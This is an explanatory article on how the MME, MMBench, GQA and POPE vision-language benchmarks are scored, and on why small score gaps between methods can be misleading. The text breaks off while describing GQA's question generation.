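# Benchmark saturation and small score differences on MME, MMBench, GQA and POPE

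## The four tests and the question of small gaps

MME, MMBench, GQA and POPE are test sets for vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and answer in text. Researchers use scores on them to compare models, and to compare methods that make a model faster, more accurate or less likely to describe things that are not in the image. In many of these comparisons the scores differ by one or two points, and in some by a few tenths of a point. Researchers disagree about how much such a gap shows, and much of the answer depends on details that results tables leave out.

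### How a model takes a test

Papers call these systems VLMs, LVLMs or MLLMs, with little difference in meaning. Most share a design that *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) divides into a vision encoder, a language model and a network that connects them. The encoder turns the image into a sequence of visual tokens, each a long list of numbers. The connecting network converts these into a form the language model can process alongside words. The language model then processes the visual tokens with the question and produces a reply, one short piece of text at a time. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023 still used in much of this research, has a language model with seven billion parameters and a connecting network with only two layers.

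An item is one test question with its image and its reference answer, which is the answer the test's makers count as correct. A split is a named part of a test set. For example, MMBench has a dev split with public answers and a test split with private answers.

An evaluation harness is the software that runs a benchmark on a model. It puts each question into a prompt, passes the prompt and image to the model, extracts an answer from the reply, compares that answer with the reference and adds up the results. Extraction can be difficult because a model that should reply with the letter B may write a sentence instead. VLMEvalKit is one widely used harness. Its stored results cover more than 100 models, and *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used them to study how far different tests overlap.

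### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Accuracy is the share of items that a model answers correctly. Yes-or-no questions also allow finer measures, which are easier to follow with real counts. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, ran a memory-saving version of LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial split of POPE. The split has 3,000 questions of the form "Is there a refrigerator in the image?", and the right answer is yes for exactly half of them.

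| | Model answers yes | Model answers no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object is in the image | 1,174 | 326 | 1,500 |
| Object is not in the image | 182 | 1,318 | 1,500 |

The model gets 1,174 + 1,318 = 2,492 questions right, an accuracy of 83.1%. Precision is the share of its yes answers that are correct: 1,174 out of 1,356, or 86.6%. Recall is the share of the objects really present that it confirms: 1,174 out of 1,500, or 78.3%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays closer to the lower value:

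F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 82.2%

F1 does not directly count the 1,318 correct no answers, so a model that answers yes to every question gets an F1 of 66.7% (from 100% recall and 50% precision), although its accuracy is no better than chance. MultiModal-GPT, an early model that Li and colleagues tested on the same split, answered yes every time and got exactly that score. An F1 in the high sixties on POPE can therefore come from a model that does not use the image.

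The same counts show that a small gap can come from very few answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly said no to 326 of the 3,000 questions. If it had said yes to 15 of those, its F1 would have risen by 0.6 points, from 82.2 to 82.8.

The standard error of a score is roughly how far the score would typically move if the test's makers had drawn a different set of questions of the same kind. A test has reached saturation when it no longer separates the best models, whether or not their scores are near 100%. Developers often use the word more narrowly. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, applies it to scores of 98% and above.

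### The four tests

GQA (Hudson and Manning, 2019) is the oldest of the four tests. Its questions, such as "Is the bowl to the right of the green apple?", are generated by computer from detailed annotations of photographs. The other three tests date from 2023, when researchers had begun to attach vision encoders to large language models and needed ways to compare the results. MME (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has yes-or-no questions in 14 subtasks, which range from counting objects to translating a line of Chinese. MMBench (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) has multiple-choice questions on 20 abilities. POPE (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) measures only object hallucination, the tendency of a model to report objects that are not in the image.

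| Test | Year | Makers | Question format | Number of questions | Headline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 2019 | Stanford University | Question with a short answer, often one word | 1.7 million after balancing, 70% of them for training | Accuracy |
| MME | 2023 | Tencent Youtu Lab, Xiamen University | Yes or no, two questions per image | 2,374 | Accuracy plus accuracy+, summed over the subtasks, at most 2,800 |
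| MMBench | 2023, revised 2024 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and four universities | Multiple choice, two to four options | 3,217 in the revised version | Accuracy under CircularEval |
| POPE | 2023 | Renmin University of China, Meituan | Yes or no | 9,000 in three splits | F1 |

Accuracy+ is the share of images for which a model answers both questions correctly. Under CircularEval, a question counts as solved only if the model picks the right option in every rotation of the options. A point means one percentage point of accuracy or F1, except on MME, where it means one unit of the 2,800-point scale. A 15-point gain would be very large on GQA, but on MME it is about half a percent of the maximum.

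### Who uses them now

The four tests appear most often in academic papers about methods. The most active area among these may be visual token compression, which drops or merges visual tokens so that a model runs faster. *Centering before Pruning* (2026) evaluates such a method on 11 tests that it describes as widely used, including all four, and cites prior studies to explain the selection. *From Token Importance to Conditional Removability* (2026) reports all four in a single table of ten tests, for LLaVA-1.5-7B with its visual tokens cut from 576 to 64 and then to 32. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) follows what it calls the standard LLaVA protocol, which also includes the four. Following convention lets researchers compare a new method with earlier ones, because earlier papers published their scores on these tests.

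Some researchers doubt that these tests are suitable for comparing compression methods. In *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) deleted visual tokens at random in ten trials and checked which questions a model still answered correctly. On GQA, MMBench and POPE, under most of the settings they tried, the model answered more than 80% of the examples correctly in at least eight of the ten trials. Those examples can hardly show the benefit of choosing tokens carefully, so any difference between two compression methods has to come mainly from the remaining fifth or less.

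Hallucination research relies mainly on POPE, often alongside MME. Reported gains vary in size. *RVSD* (2026), which changes how a model selects its words, reports that average F1 on POPE rose from 81.6 to 85.0 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Smaller gains are also common. Jayakumar and Thilak looked up the gains that six papers from 2024 to 2026 reported for the same model on the adversarial split. Four were under two points (0.70, 0.80, 0.96 and 1.60), and the other two were 5.76 and 10.81 points.

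Papers on training methods tend to use the tests to check that a model has kept its general abilities. *PEAR* (2026) proposes a change to reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards, and compares five such methods on the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. All five score between 83.45% and 83.93% of the maximum on MME, and four of them are within 0.7 points of each other on POPE. The proposed method has the best average over MME, POPE and two newer tests, 72.44 against 72.09 for the runner-up, but comes fourth of five on POPE.

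Developers of small models still report some of the four tests too. In *On Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models*, Stevens gathered published scores for models of up to roughly eight billion parameters. These included scores on MME and POPE, and on tests of reading charts and documents. Stevens also concluded that these developers do not agree on which tests matter most.

The four tests have largely disappeared from reports on the leading models. OpenAI's evaluation tables for GPT-6 Astra include none of them. The image-based tests in those tables are instead ScreenSpot-Pro, in which a model locates elements on a computer screen, OSWorld 2.0, in which it operates a computer, and BenchCAD, which concerns technical design. When Google announced Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier flagship, it highlighted MMMU Pro and Video MMMU, which contain university-level problems.

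The dispute over small gaps is mostly about comparing methods, not about which company has the best model. Typically, a research group has altered one open model of modest size in two ways and wants to know which alteration is better. Because the two versions share nearly everything, one would expect their scores to be close even if one method were truly better. Small gaps are therefore hard to avoid, and a gap's size alone is not a good reason to dismiss it.

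### An invented example

Suppose a paper introduces method B, a new way to compress visual tokens, and compares it with an older method A. Both methods cut the visual tokens of the same base model to the same number. The scores below are invented but realistic. For comparison, *From Token Importance to Conditional Removability* reports that the uncompressed LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 61.9 on GQA, 85.9 on POPE, 64.7 on MMBench and 1,506.5 on MME.

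| Test | Method A | Method B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA, accuracy | 59.8 | 60.2 | +0.4 |
| POPE, F1 | 84.1 | 84.7 | +0.6 |
| MMBench dev, accuracy | 62.9 | 63.7 | +0.8 |
| MME, perception part | 1,448 | 1,463 | +15 |

The last row needs explaining because MME has two parts, perception (2,000 points) and cognition (800 points), and papers on token compression often report only perception, as *Don't Ask the LLM* does. This can mislead readers who compare scores across papers. For example, *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026), a paper on hallucination, gives LLaVA-1.5 an MME score of 1,810.4. That is about 300 points higher than in the compression paper, probably because the higher score includes cognition.

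A typical paper would print method B's column in bold and write that B outperforms A on all four tests. That is correct as a description of these scores, but it leaves open what else a reader may conclude from them.

The MMBench dev split has about 1,300 questions, 40% of the total, so a gap of 0.8 points is about ten questions. The 15-point lead on MME is 0.75% of the 2,000 points available, which makes it about the same size as the lead on MMBench, even though it looks like the biggest in the table.

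Each gap is also a net figure. Method B's ten-question lead is the difference between the questions that only B answered correctly and those that only A did. Even a small net change can include many changed answers. In their study of random deletion, Li and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL-8B before and after compression to a fifth of its visual tokens. They found that 8.85% of answers turned from right to wrong and 7.76% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only about one point. They also found that the model could give many of the new correct answers from the text alone, so a compressed model can gain points by guessing from the wording of the question.

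The table is presumably meant to show more than a lead of ten questions. The broader claim is that method B preserves more of what the model can extract from an image, and that someone who adopts B will notice the benefit on other images and questions. But other things could have produced the same four plus signs. Another draw of questions might have put A ahead, as might another training run (if the methods involve training), another wording of the prompt, or a harness that extracts answers by a different rule. Some of the ten questions may have a wrong reference answer, and others may not require the image. Many readers will find it persuasive that B leads on all four tests. How much that agreement adds depends on whether the four results are separate pieces of evidence, given that the same two models produced all of them.

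## How MME and POPE are built and scored

MME and POPE both consist of yes-or-no questions about images, but their scoring rules differ. On MME, one correct answer can be worth ten times as much as another. On POPE, every question in a split has the same weight, but the headline score, F1, favours models that answer yes more often. In the invented example, method B led by 15 points on MME and 0.6 points on POPE, and how many extra correct answers each lead represents depends on these rules.

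### MME's questions and images

Fu and colleagues divided MME into 14 subtasks, ten for perception and four for cognition. Four of the perception subtasks cover the presence, number, position and color of everyday objects. One covers reading text in an image (optical character recognition, or OCR), and the other five cover recognizing movie posters, celebrities, scenes, landmarks and artworks. The cognition subtasks are commonsense reasoning, arithmetic, translation from Chinese into English, and reading short pieces of code.

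Each image in MME comes with two questions, one whose correct answer is yes and one whose correct answer is no. Both end with "Please answer yes or no." Fu and colleagues also tried multiple-choice questions, but found that these could be too complex for the models of the time. They took many of the images from public collections but wrote all the questions by hand, so that a model that had seen an image in training would not also have seen the question and its answer.

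A subtask's score is the sum of accuracy and accuracy+, each in percent. The maximum is therefore 200 points per subtask, or 2,000 for the ten perception subtasks and 800 for the four cognition subtasks.

Guessing scores lower on accuracy+ than on accuracy. A model that guesses at random answers half the questions correctly but gets both right for only a quarter of the images, so it scores 50 + 25 = 75. A model that always answers yes scores 50 + 0 = 50. PandaGPT, one of the 30 models in the original study, scored exactly 50 on five subtasks (count, position, color, OCR and calculation), which suggests that it gave the same answer nearly every time.

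### What one answer is worth on MME

The subtasks have equal weight in the total, but they range in size from 20 to 200 images. A subtask with *n* images has 2*n* questions, so one more correct answer adds 100/(2*n*) = 50/*n* points of accuracy. If the model already had the image's other question right, the new answer completes the pair and also adds 100/*n* points of accuracy+, for a total of 150/*n* points.

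| Subtask | Part | Images | Points for an answer that completes a pair | Points for an answer that does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCR | Perception | 20 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Calculation, translation, code | Cognition | 20 each | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Existence, count, position, color | Perception | 30 each | 5 | 1.67 |
| Commonsense reasoning | Cognition | 70 | 2.14 | 0.71 |
| Movie posters | Perception | 147 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
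| Celebrities | Perception | 170 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Scenes, landmarks, artworks | Perception | 200 each | 0.75 | 0.25 |

MME has 1,187 images. The four 20-image subtasks contain 80 of them, or about 7%, but account for 800 of the 2,800 points, or 29%. The perception part, which some papers report alone, has a similar imbalance. Half of its 2,000 points come from the five subtasks on everyday objects and OCR, which together have 140 of its 1,057 images.

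Method B's 15-point lead on perception could therefore come from two more correct answers on OCR, three on counting or twenty on landmarks, if each completes a correct pair, and the total score alone does not show which.

The weights also changed the order of models in the original study. InfMLLM came second on perception with 1,567.99 points and SPHINX third with 1,560.15, although SPHINX answered about 50 more questions correctly (roughly 1,819 against 1,769, calculated from the published percentages). Most of SPHINX's advantage was on celebrities and artworks, where a correct answer is worth less than a point. InfMLLM answered only six more OCR questions correctly, but gained 45 points from them.

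In the same ranking, LLaVA was fifth and XComposer-VL sixth, 2.86 points behind. On OCR, XComposer-VL answered both questions correctly for ten images and only one for each of the other ten. One more correct answer on OCR would have completed a pair, added 7.5 points and moved it past LLaVA.

The subtask rankings are even coarser. Five models tied for first on the existence subtask with 195 points, which means each answered one of the 60 questions wrong. The next models scored 190, with two wrong answers each.

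Accuracy+ can also separate models that gave the same number of correct answers. On calculation, Lion and Skywork-MM each answered 26 of the 40 questions correctly. Lion answered both questions correctly for eight images and Skywork-MM did so for six, so Lion scored 105 and Skywork-MM scored 95.

There is a reasonable case for weighting the subtasks equally, because five of them (posters, celebrities, scenes, landmarks and artworks) contain 77% of the images. If every question counted the same, MME would mostly measure whether a model recognizes famous people, places and works, and reading text or counting would hardly affect the score. However, equal weights also let a few dozen questions change the total a lot, which makes its chance error larger than 2,374 questions would suggest.

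Hallucination researchers often use an even smaller part of the test. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) follows earlier papers in using only existence, count, position and color, and *Generate, but Verify* (2025) uses the same four subtasks under the name MME-Hall. This subset has 120 images, 240 questions and a maximum of 800 points. A 15-point gain can come from three more correct answers, because the subset leaves out the large subtasks, where each answer changes the score by less.

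### GPT-4V's zero on celebrities

GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, scored zero on celebrities in the original MME study. The questions have the form "Is the actor inside the red box named" followed by a name. Fu and colleagues explain that GPT-4V refused to answer questions about individuals, so the score does not measure its visual ability. The refusals followed OpenAI's policy. OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) system card* (2023) reports that, in tests on photographs of celebrities, politicians and private individuals, OpenAI could steer the model to refuse such requests more than 98% of the time.

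MME counts any reply that does not begin with yes or no as wrong, including refusals. GPT-4V therefore scored lower by refusing the celebrity questions than it would have by guessing at random, which earns about 75 points.

GPT-4V came tenth on perception with 1,409.43 points. Without the celebrity subtask, it would have come second to WeMM, which would have had 1,442.54. Even this may understate GPT-4V's abilities, since it also declined some questions about art in private collections. On cognition, where refusals were not an issue, GPT-4V came first with 517 points, 71 more than the runner-up.

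A buyer who needs a model that names people in photographs might want refusals to count as failures, but the tenth place is misleading for anyone who wants to know how well a model perceives images. A method that makes a model wordier or more cautious can cause a smaller version of the same problem. The model's MME score may fall because some replies no longer begin with yes or no, even though it understands the images as well as before. MiniGPT-4 got none of the 40 translation questions right. Guessing would almost never produce that result, so its replies were probably in the wrong format.

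### What MME covers

Fu and colleagues present MME as a comprehensive evaluation of perception and cognition, and it covers a wide range for a test of its size. However, some of the perception questions also test knowledge, such as whether the actor in the red box has a certain name. Fu and colleagues themselves describe the five recognition subtasks as being more about knowledge.

The cognition part is narrow. Three of its four subtasks have 20 images each, and Fu and colleagues deliberately kept them easy, with basic translations and arithmetic problems such as addition and multiplication. No MME question requires a model to describe an image, explain an answer or choose among several options, so a model that is better at these things may score no higher on MME.

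### How POPE chooses its questions

POPE is much narrower than MME and measures only object hallucination. Li and colleagues built it because they were dissatisfied with CHAIR, an older measure that counts the absent objects a model mentions when it describes an image. CHAIR scores depend heavily on how the request is worded. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for a short caption, 32.7% of its captions contained an absent object, compared with 62.7% when they asked for a brief description. CHAIR also needs hand-written rules to find the objects in a caption. POPE instead uses direct questions such as "Is there a car in the image?", which Li and colleagues found less sensitive to wording.

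They selected 500 photographs from COCO, a public collection in which human annotators have marked objects of 80 kinds. Each photograph has six questions. Three are about objects that the annotators marked, so the right answer is yes. The other three are about objects that they did not mark, so the right answer is no. Li and colleagues chose these absent objects in three ways, which produced the three splits:

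- **Random:** three absent objects picked at random.
- **Popular:** the three objects that are most common in the whole collection but absent from this photograph.
- **Adversarial:** the three absent objects that most often appear together with the objects in this photograph.

A random absent object is usually easy to rule out, since a model can reject a giraffe in a kitchen from the scene alone. Popular objects are harder because they appear so often in training that a model may report them by default. Li and colleagues found evidence of this in captions from four models, where roughly half of the falsely reported objects were among COCO's ten most common. In the adversarial split, the scene itself also suggests the absent objects. One photograph in the Hugging Face copy of this split shows a person, a fork and a spoon, and the correct answer is no for its three questions about a car, a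 cup and a dining table. A model that infers what is in the picture from the cutlery will probably report at least the table.

Many of the questions in the same copy are also about the same few objects. Of the first 50 questions in the adversarial split whose correct answer is "no", 11 are about a car and 7 about a dining table. A method that makes a model less likely to report absent cars could noticeably raise its score on this split, even if the model still reports other absent objects as often as before.

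False alarms, meaning yes answers about absent objects, rise across the splits in the expected order. Each split has 1,500 questions whose correct answer is no. Jayakumar and Thilak counted the false alarms for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and Neuhaus and Hein (2025) counted them for 17 newer models in *RePOPE*, two of which appear below.

| Model | False alarms, random | False alarms, popular | False alarms, adversarial |
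|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43 | 112 | 182 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 60 | 229 | 361 |
| Ovis2-8B | 22 | 74 | 132 |

### The shared yes-questions

Neuhaus and Hein point out that POPE's three splits use the same 500 photographs and the same 1,500 yes-questions. Only the no-questions differ. The usual total of 9,000 questions therefore contains at most 6,000 different ones, made up of 1,500 yes-questions and up to 4,500 no-questions. The real number is probably lower, because when an object is both common in the collection and typical of the scene, the same question appears in the popular and the adversarial split.

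POPE's three splits share the same yes-questions, so gains on the three splits are not independent. If LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered "yes" to 15 more of these questions, its F1 on the adversarial split would rise by 0.6 points. By Jayakumar and Thilak's counts, the same 15 answers would also add about 0.6 points on each of the other two splits, so a results table would show three improvements from a single change. Averaging the three splits also counts every yes-question three times.

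In practice the overlap is not always perfect. LLaVA-1.5-7B confirmed 1,191 objects on the random and popular splits but only 1,174 on the adversarial split. Small differences between the files could be the reason. In the Hugging Face copy, some adversarial questions end with the misspelled phrase "in the imange". If the phrase is spelled correctly in the other splits, the model did not receive exactly the same questions each time.

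### How F1 treats a leaning towards yes

Li and colleagues chose F1 as POPE's main score, and it is still the primary one on the *POPE* page of EvalScope, a current evaluation harness. Papers often add accuracy, precision and recall, as *Beyond Logits* (2026) does. Accuracy would also have been a natural main score, since the answer to half of the questions in each split is yes. F1 and accuracy can disagree, in a predictable direction.

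F1 can be written in terms of two counts: *T*, the number of correct yes answers, and *Y*, the number of all yes answers. With 1,500 objects really present,

F1 = 2*T* / (*Y* + 1,500)

Two models that each make 300 mistakes on a POPE split, and so both have an accuracy of 90%, can have different F1 scores. If the first never reports an absent object but misses 300 real ones, its F1 is 88.9. If the second finds every real object but also reports 300 absent ones, its F1 is 90.9. The second model scores two points higher even though it hallucinates more and POPE is a test of hallucination.

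A model that always answers yes gets an F1 of 66.7 on POPE, while a model that flips a coin has the same accuracy but an F1 of 50. The order reverses on MME, where constant yes answers score 50 points per subtask and coin flips score 75.

Smaller leanings toward yes or no matter more when comparing methods. On the adversarial split, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 83.1% accuracy and 82.2 F1. Suppose a method changes 100 of the model's no answers to yes, and the object is present in 50 of those cases. The model gains 50 correct answers and loses 50, so its accuracy stays the same, but its F1 rises to 82.8. Changes no more accurate than chance have raised F1 by 0.6 points, as much as method B's lead in the invented example.

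In the F1 formula, changing an answer from no to yes always adds 1 to the denominator, and it adds 2 to the numerator if the object is present. On average, the change raises F1 whenever the chance that the object is present is greater than half the current F1. For a model with an F1 of 82, that threshold is 41%, while accuracy rises only if the chance is above 50%. A method can therefore raise F1 by making a model say yes when the object is more likely to be absent.

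Neuhaus and Hein's results contain a real case. Their main purpose was to correct POPE's labels, but they also scored all 17 models with the original ones. Averaged over the three splits, the top two models by F1 were these:

| | F1 | Accuracy | Share of yes answers | Real objects confirmed (of 1,500) | False alarms (of 1,500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1 | 89.5 | 54.0% | 1,402 | 217 |
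| Ovis2-8B | 90.0 | 90.5 | 45.5% | 1,290 | 76 |

On POPE, InternVL2.5-26B leads Ovis2-8B by 0.1 points of F1 but trails it by a full point of accuracy. It found 112 more real objects per split than Ovis2-8B but also reported about 141 more absent ones. Ovis2-8B is clearly the better model for someone who cares about hallucination, meaning reports of objects that aren't there. Other models' ranks change more between the two metrics. InternVL2.5-78B is twelfth by F1 but tied for fourth by accuracy, because it answers yes only 43.7% of the time.

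The choice of split also changes how models rank. InternVL2.5-26B is first on the random split and ninth on the adversarial one, while Ovis2-8B is the reverse. On the random split, most models raise so few false alarms that F1 depends mainly on how many real objects they find, which favours models that readily answer yes. On the adversarial split, the same tendency leads to hundreds of false alarms. A paper that reports only one split may therefore favour one kind of model.

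Some researchers report extra measures that show whether a model favours one answer. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025), which introduces a variant of the test called POPEv2, adds the true negative rate, the share of no-questions that a model answers correctly. By this measure, Ovis2-8B scores 94.9% and InternVL2.5-26B scores 85.6% in Neuhaus and Hein's results. The same paper also reports how far the share of yes answers lies from 50%. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* similarly reports the gap between the actual and expected share of yes answers. Readers can use either figure alongside F1 to see whether a gain came with a shift towards yes.

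### What POPE covers

Yes-or-no questions measure hallucination indirectly, because users mostly encounter it in longer replies. Li and colleagues therefore checked whether models' answers on POPE agree with what they write in captions. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned 664 of the objects in the questions, and the model had answered yes for all of them. MiniGPT-4 had answered yes for 961 of the 1,034 objects its captions mentioned. This agreement is good evidence that the answers were not just a reaction to the question format, at least for these two models from 2023. It does not show how a model behaves in a long description, where it can mention objects that were not in any question.

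POPE's questions ask only whether an object is present, so mistakes such as calling a red car blue or counting two dogs as three do not affect a model's score. The standard version covers only COCO's 80 object categories, but some papers, such as *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025), use a larger version with images from three datasets.

Li and colleagues warn that a higher POPE score does not necessarily mean a more capable model, and their own results include an example. On a version of POPE with images from GQA, MiniGPT-4 had a higher F1 than LLaVA (67.1 against 66.6), but LLaVA did better on GQA's own questions (47.6% against 42.2%). Both F1 scores are also close to the 66.7 that a model gets by always answering yes, so the half-point difference is weak evidence even about hallucination.

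## How MMBench and GQA are built and scored

A guess is less likely to be right on MMBench than on the yes-or-no questions of MME and POPE, and much less likely on GQA's open questions, since GQA has 1,878 possible answers. But MMBench and GQA scores also depend on things other than what a model can see. MMBench's CircularEval also rewards a model for keeping the same answer when the options are reordered, and GQA's scoring rule rewards it for using the same word as the answer key.

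### MMBench's questions and splits

Liu and colleagues sorted MMBench's questions into three levels of abilities. The top level separates perception from reasoning, the middle level divides each into three groups, and the bottom level contains 20 specific abilities. Perception includes judging the mood of a whole image, reading text and comparing two objects. Reasoning includes working out what a tool is for, how two people are related and what a bar chart shows. About 80% of the questions use images from the internet, and the rest use public collections such as COCO.

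In the revised version of MMBench, every ability has at least 125 questions. Each question counts equally toward the overall score, so a few dozen questions cannot dominate it as they can on MME. Scores for single abilities are much less stable because the dev split may have only about 50 questions for an ability, which makes each question worth two points of that ability's score.

Developers get a test score by submitting their models' replies to a server that holds the private answers. The dev and test splits can rank models differently. MiniCPM-V beat LLaVA-1.5-7B by 2.3 points on dev (64.8 against 62.5) but trailed it by 2.0 points on test (61.4 against 63.4). The dev answers are public, so a model can be tuned to them, but the reversal could also come from the two splits containing different questions. In the invented example, Method B's lead on dev is about a third the size of MiniCPM-V's.

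### Two filters and two versions

Liu and colleagues used two filters to find bad questions. For the first, three language models (GPT-4, Gemini-Pro and Qwen-Max) tried to answer every question without the image. If all three succeeded (the paper says "more than two"), a person checked the question and removed it if it was unsuitable. GPT-4 Turbo then solved only 2.9% of the test split without images, which Liu and colleagues describe as the level of random guessing. A model from a family not used in the filtering might have done a little better, because the filter targeted questions that GPT-4 could solve.

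The second filter targeted errors such as repeated options and wrong reference answers. Five vision-language models answered the questions, and a person checked every question that none of them got right. A wrong reference answer could still get through if one of the five models gave the same wrong answer. Liu and colleagues also found unsuitable questions in MME when they tried their filters on it.

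The first version of MMBench, from 2023, had 2,974 questions, and version 1.1, from 2024, has 3,217. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, and papers do not always state which one they used. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, *From Token Importance to Conditional Removability* gives an MMBench score of 64.7, while Liu and colleagues give 62.5 for the dev split of version 1.1. This 2.2-point difference for the same model is larger than many of the gaps between methods, and the version, the split or the evaluation harness could explain it.

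### CircularEval

Under CircularEval, a model receives each question as many times as there are options, with the options shifted by one place each time. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a question about how many apples are in an image, where the correct answer is four.

| Pass | A | B | C | D | Right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | A | Right |
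| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | D | Right |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | C | Wrong |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | B | No longer matters |

The model fails the question because it got the third pass wrong, so the harness can skip the fourth. If a model replies with a sentence instead of a letter, a language model matches the reply to an option.

Liu and colleagues introduced CircularEval because some models prefer a particular letter. A model that always answers A gets about a quarter of four-option questions right in a single pass but none under CircularEval. OpenFlamingo v2 came close to this, scoring 36.7% on the dev split in a single pass and 2.6% under CircularEval. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish test for vision-language models, still uses the rule.

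The results below are from 2024, so their ranking is only of historical interest. The single-pass scores are calculated from the drops that Liu and colleagues report.

| Model | Single pass | CircularEval | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 83.8 | 79.1 | 4.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 85.1 | 76.4 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4V | 85.1 | 74.3 | 10.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.8 | 67.2 | 8.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.7 | 62.5 | 11.2 |
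| Qwen-VL-Chat | 76.9 | 59.5 | 17.4 |
| OpenFlamingo v2 | 36.7 | 2.6 | 34.1 |

Under CircularEval, the gap between the two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 grew from 2.1 to 4.7 points. Liu and colleagues see this as an advantage of the method, which they think generally reveals larger differences between models. However, it also reversed the order of two models. Qwen-VL-Chat was 3.2 points ahead of LLaVA-1.5-7B in a single pass but 3.0 points behind it under CircularEval.

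Refusals count as failures on MMBench, as they do on MME, and a single refusal in four passes fails the question. GPT-4V refused to answer in 1.8% of cases, mostly on questions about celebrities. It scored 74.3 on the test split, behind Qwen-VL-Max at 75.4. If every refused question counted as solved, GPT-4V would lead Qwen-VL-Max by 76.2 to 75.5.

### Why the rule widens gaps

Part of the widening is simple arithmetic. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share *k* of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its expected scores are

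single pass: *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

CircularEval: *k* + (1 − *k*)/256

because a guess now has to be right four times in a row. A model that knows 62% of the answers scores 71.5% in a single pass, and one that knows 66% scores 74.5%. Under CircularEval they score 62.1% and 66.1%, so the gap grows from three points to four. The weaker model guesses on more questions and therefore gets more lucky answers, which had hidden part of the difference.

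The gap between the two LLaVA models more than doubled, probably not just because of lucky guesses but also because the smaller model had more questions that it answered correctly in some orders and incorrectly in others. In the extreme case, a model has the same independent chance *p* of being right on every pass of every question, and solves a share *p*⁴ of the questions under CircularEval. Scores of 90% and 92% then become 65.6% and 71.6%, so a two-point gap becomes six points. (Below about 63%, the same formula makes gaps narrower.) Real models are far more consistent. The formula predicts 29.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, less than half its actual score.

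### Whether a wider gap is more reliable

A wider gap is more reliable only if it has grown faster than its standard error. In the guessing example, the gap grows by a third and its standard error by about 8% (treating the two scores as independent), so the ratio of gap to standard error rises by 23%.

But CircularEval also collects up to four times as many answers, which could instead be averaged, with each right answer earning a quarter of a question's credit. Averaging would improve the same ratio by 16% in the guessing example. In the extreme case with independent passes, averaging would double the ratio, while CircularEval would raise it by only 86%. Much of the gain in reliability comes from asking each question several times, and the all-or-nothing rule adds little to that gain or even loses some of it.

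CircularEval also changes what the score measures, because it combines accuracy and sensitivity to option order in one number. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), which tests ways of answering multiple-choice questions, treats these as separate properties and notes that a method may improve one without the other. A compression method could therefore gain a point on MMBench by making the model's answers depend less on option order, even if the model extracts no more information from the image. Rewarding this consistency is reasonable, since an answer that changes with the order was probably a guess, but a paper that claims better vision needs other evidence.

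Some of the variation in answers doesn't come from option order. In *FrameEvidence*, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 the same 288 spatial questions twice with the options in the same order. Its accuracy hardly changed (45.5% and 45.1%), but 46.5% of its answers changed, and it was right both times on only 28.5% of the questions. When they rotated the options between two runs, it was right both times on 28.1% to 31.3% of the questions, about the same as when the order stayed fixed. These were hard questions, and the model's replies included some randomness. An open model that always picks its most likely next word should vary less when the prompt stays the same.

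CircularEval does not find every case of order sensitivity either. Four options have 24 possible orders, and it tests only four of them, the rotations. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that these rotations reveal 76.9% of the questions where a model's correctness depends on the order across all 24.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, concluded that a single pass without the rotations is enough for a fair comparison. They scored GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions with and without the rotations on three spatial tests, and the order of the three models never changed. Most gaps widened with the rotations. On SITE, GPT-5's lead over the mini version rose from 4.2 to 14.1 points. One gap narrowed, from 7.9 to 4.5 points. Their conclusion seems right for models this far apart, but it is less convincing for gaps of one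 or two points, given that Qwen-VL-Chat and LLaVA-1.5-7B changed places with a gap of three.

Under the rule, a ten-question lead for method B on MMBench dev could come from as few as ten answers out of about 5,000, if method A picked the right option in three of the four passes on each of those questions.

### From a scene graph to a GQA question

GQA's answers come from scene graphs rather than from people who read the questions. A scene graph is a structured record of the objects in a photograph, their attributes and the relations between them. Hudson and Manning took most of their scene graphs from an earlier collection, Visual Genome, in which people had described images in their own words. They merged synonyms and removed rare terms, which left 1,740 kinds of object, 620 attributes and 330 relations.

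Suppose that a graph contains a red apple, a white table and the relation "on" between them. Hudson and Manning's question engine has 524 sentence patterns in 117 groups, and one of these asks for the color of an object. The engine fills the pattern with a description that identifies the object, and the result is "What color is the apple on the white table?" Each question also has a functional program, which lists the steps that lead to the answer:

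1. Select the table.
2. Check that it is white.
3. Find the apple that is on it.
4. Look up the apple's color.

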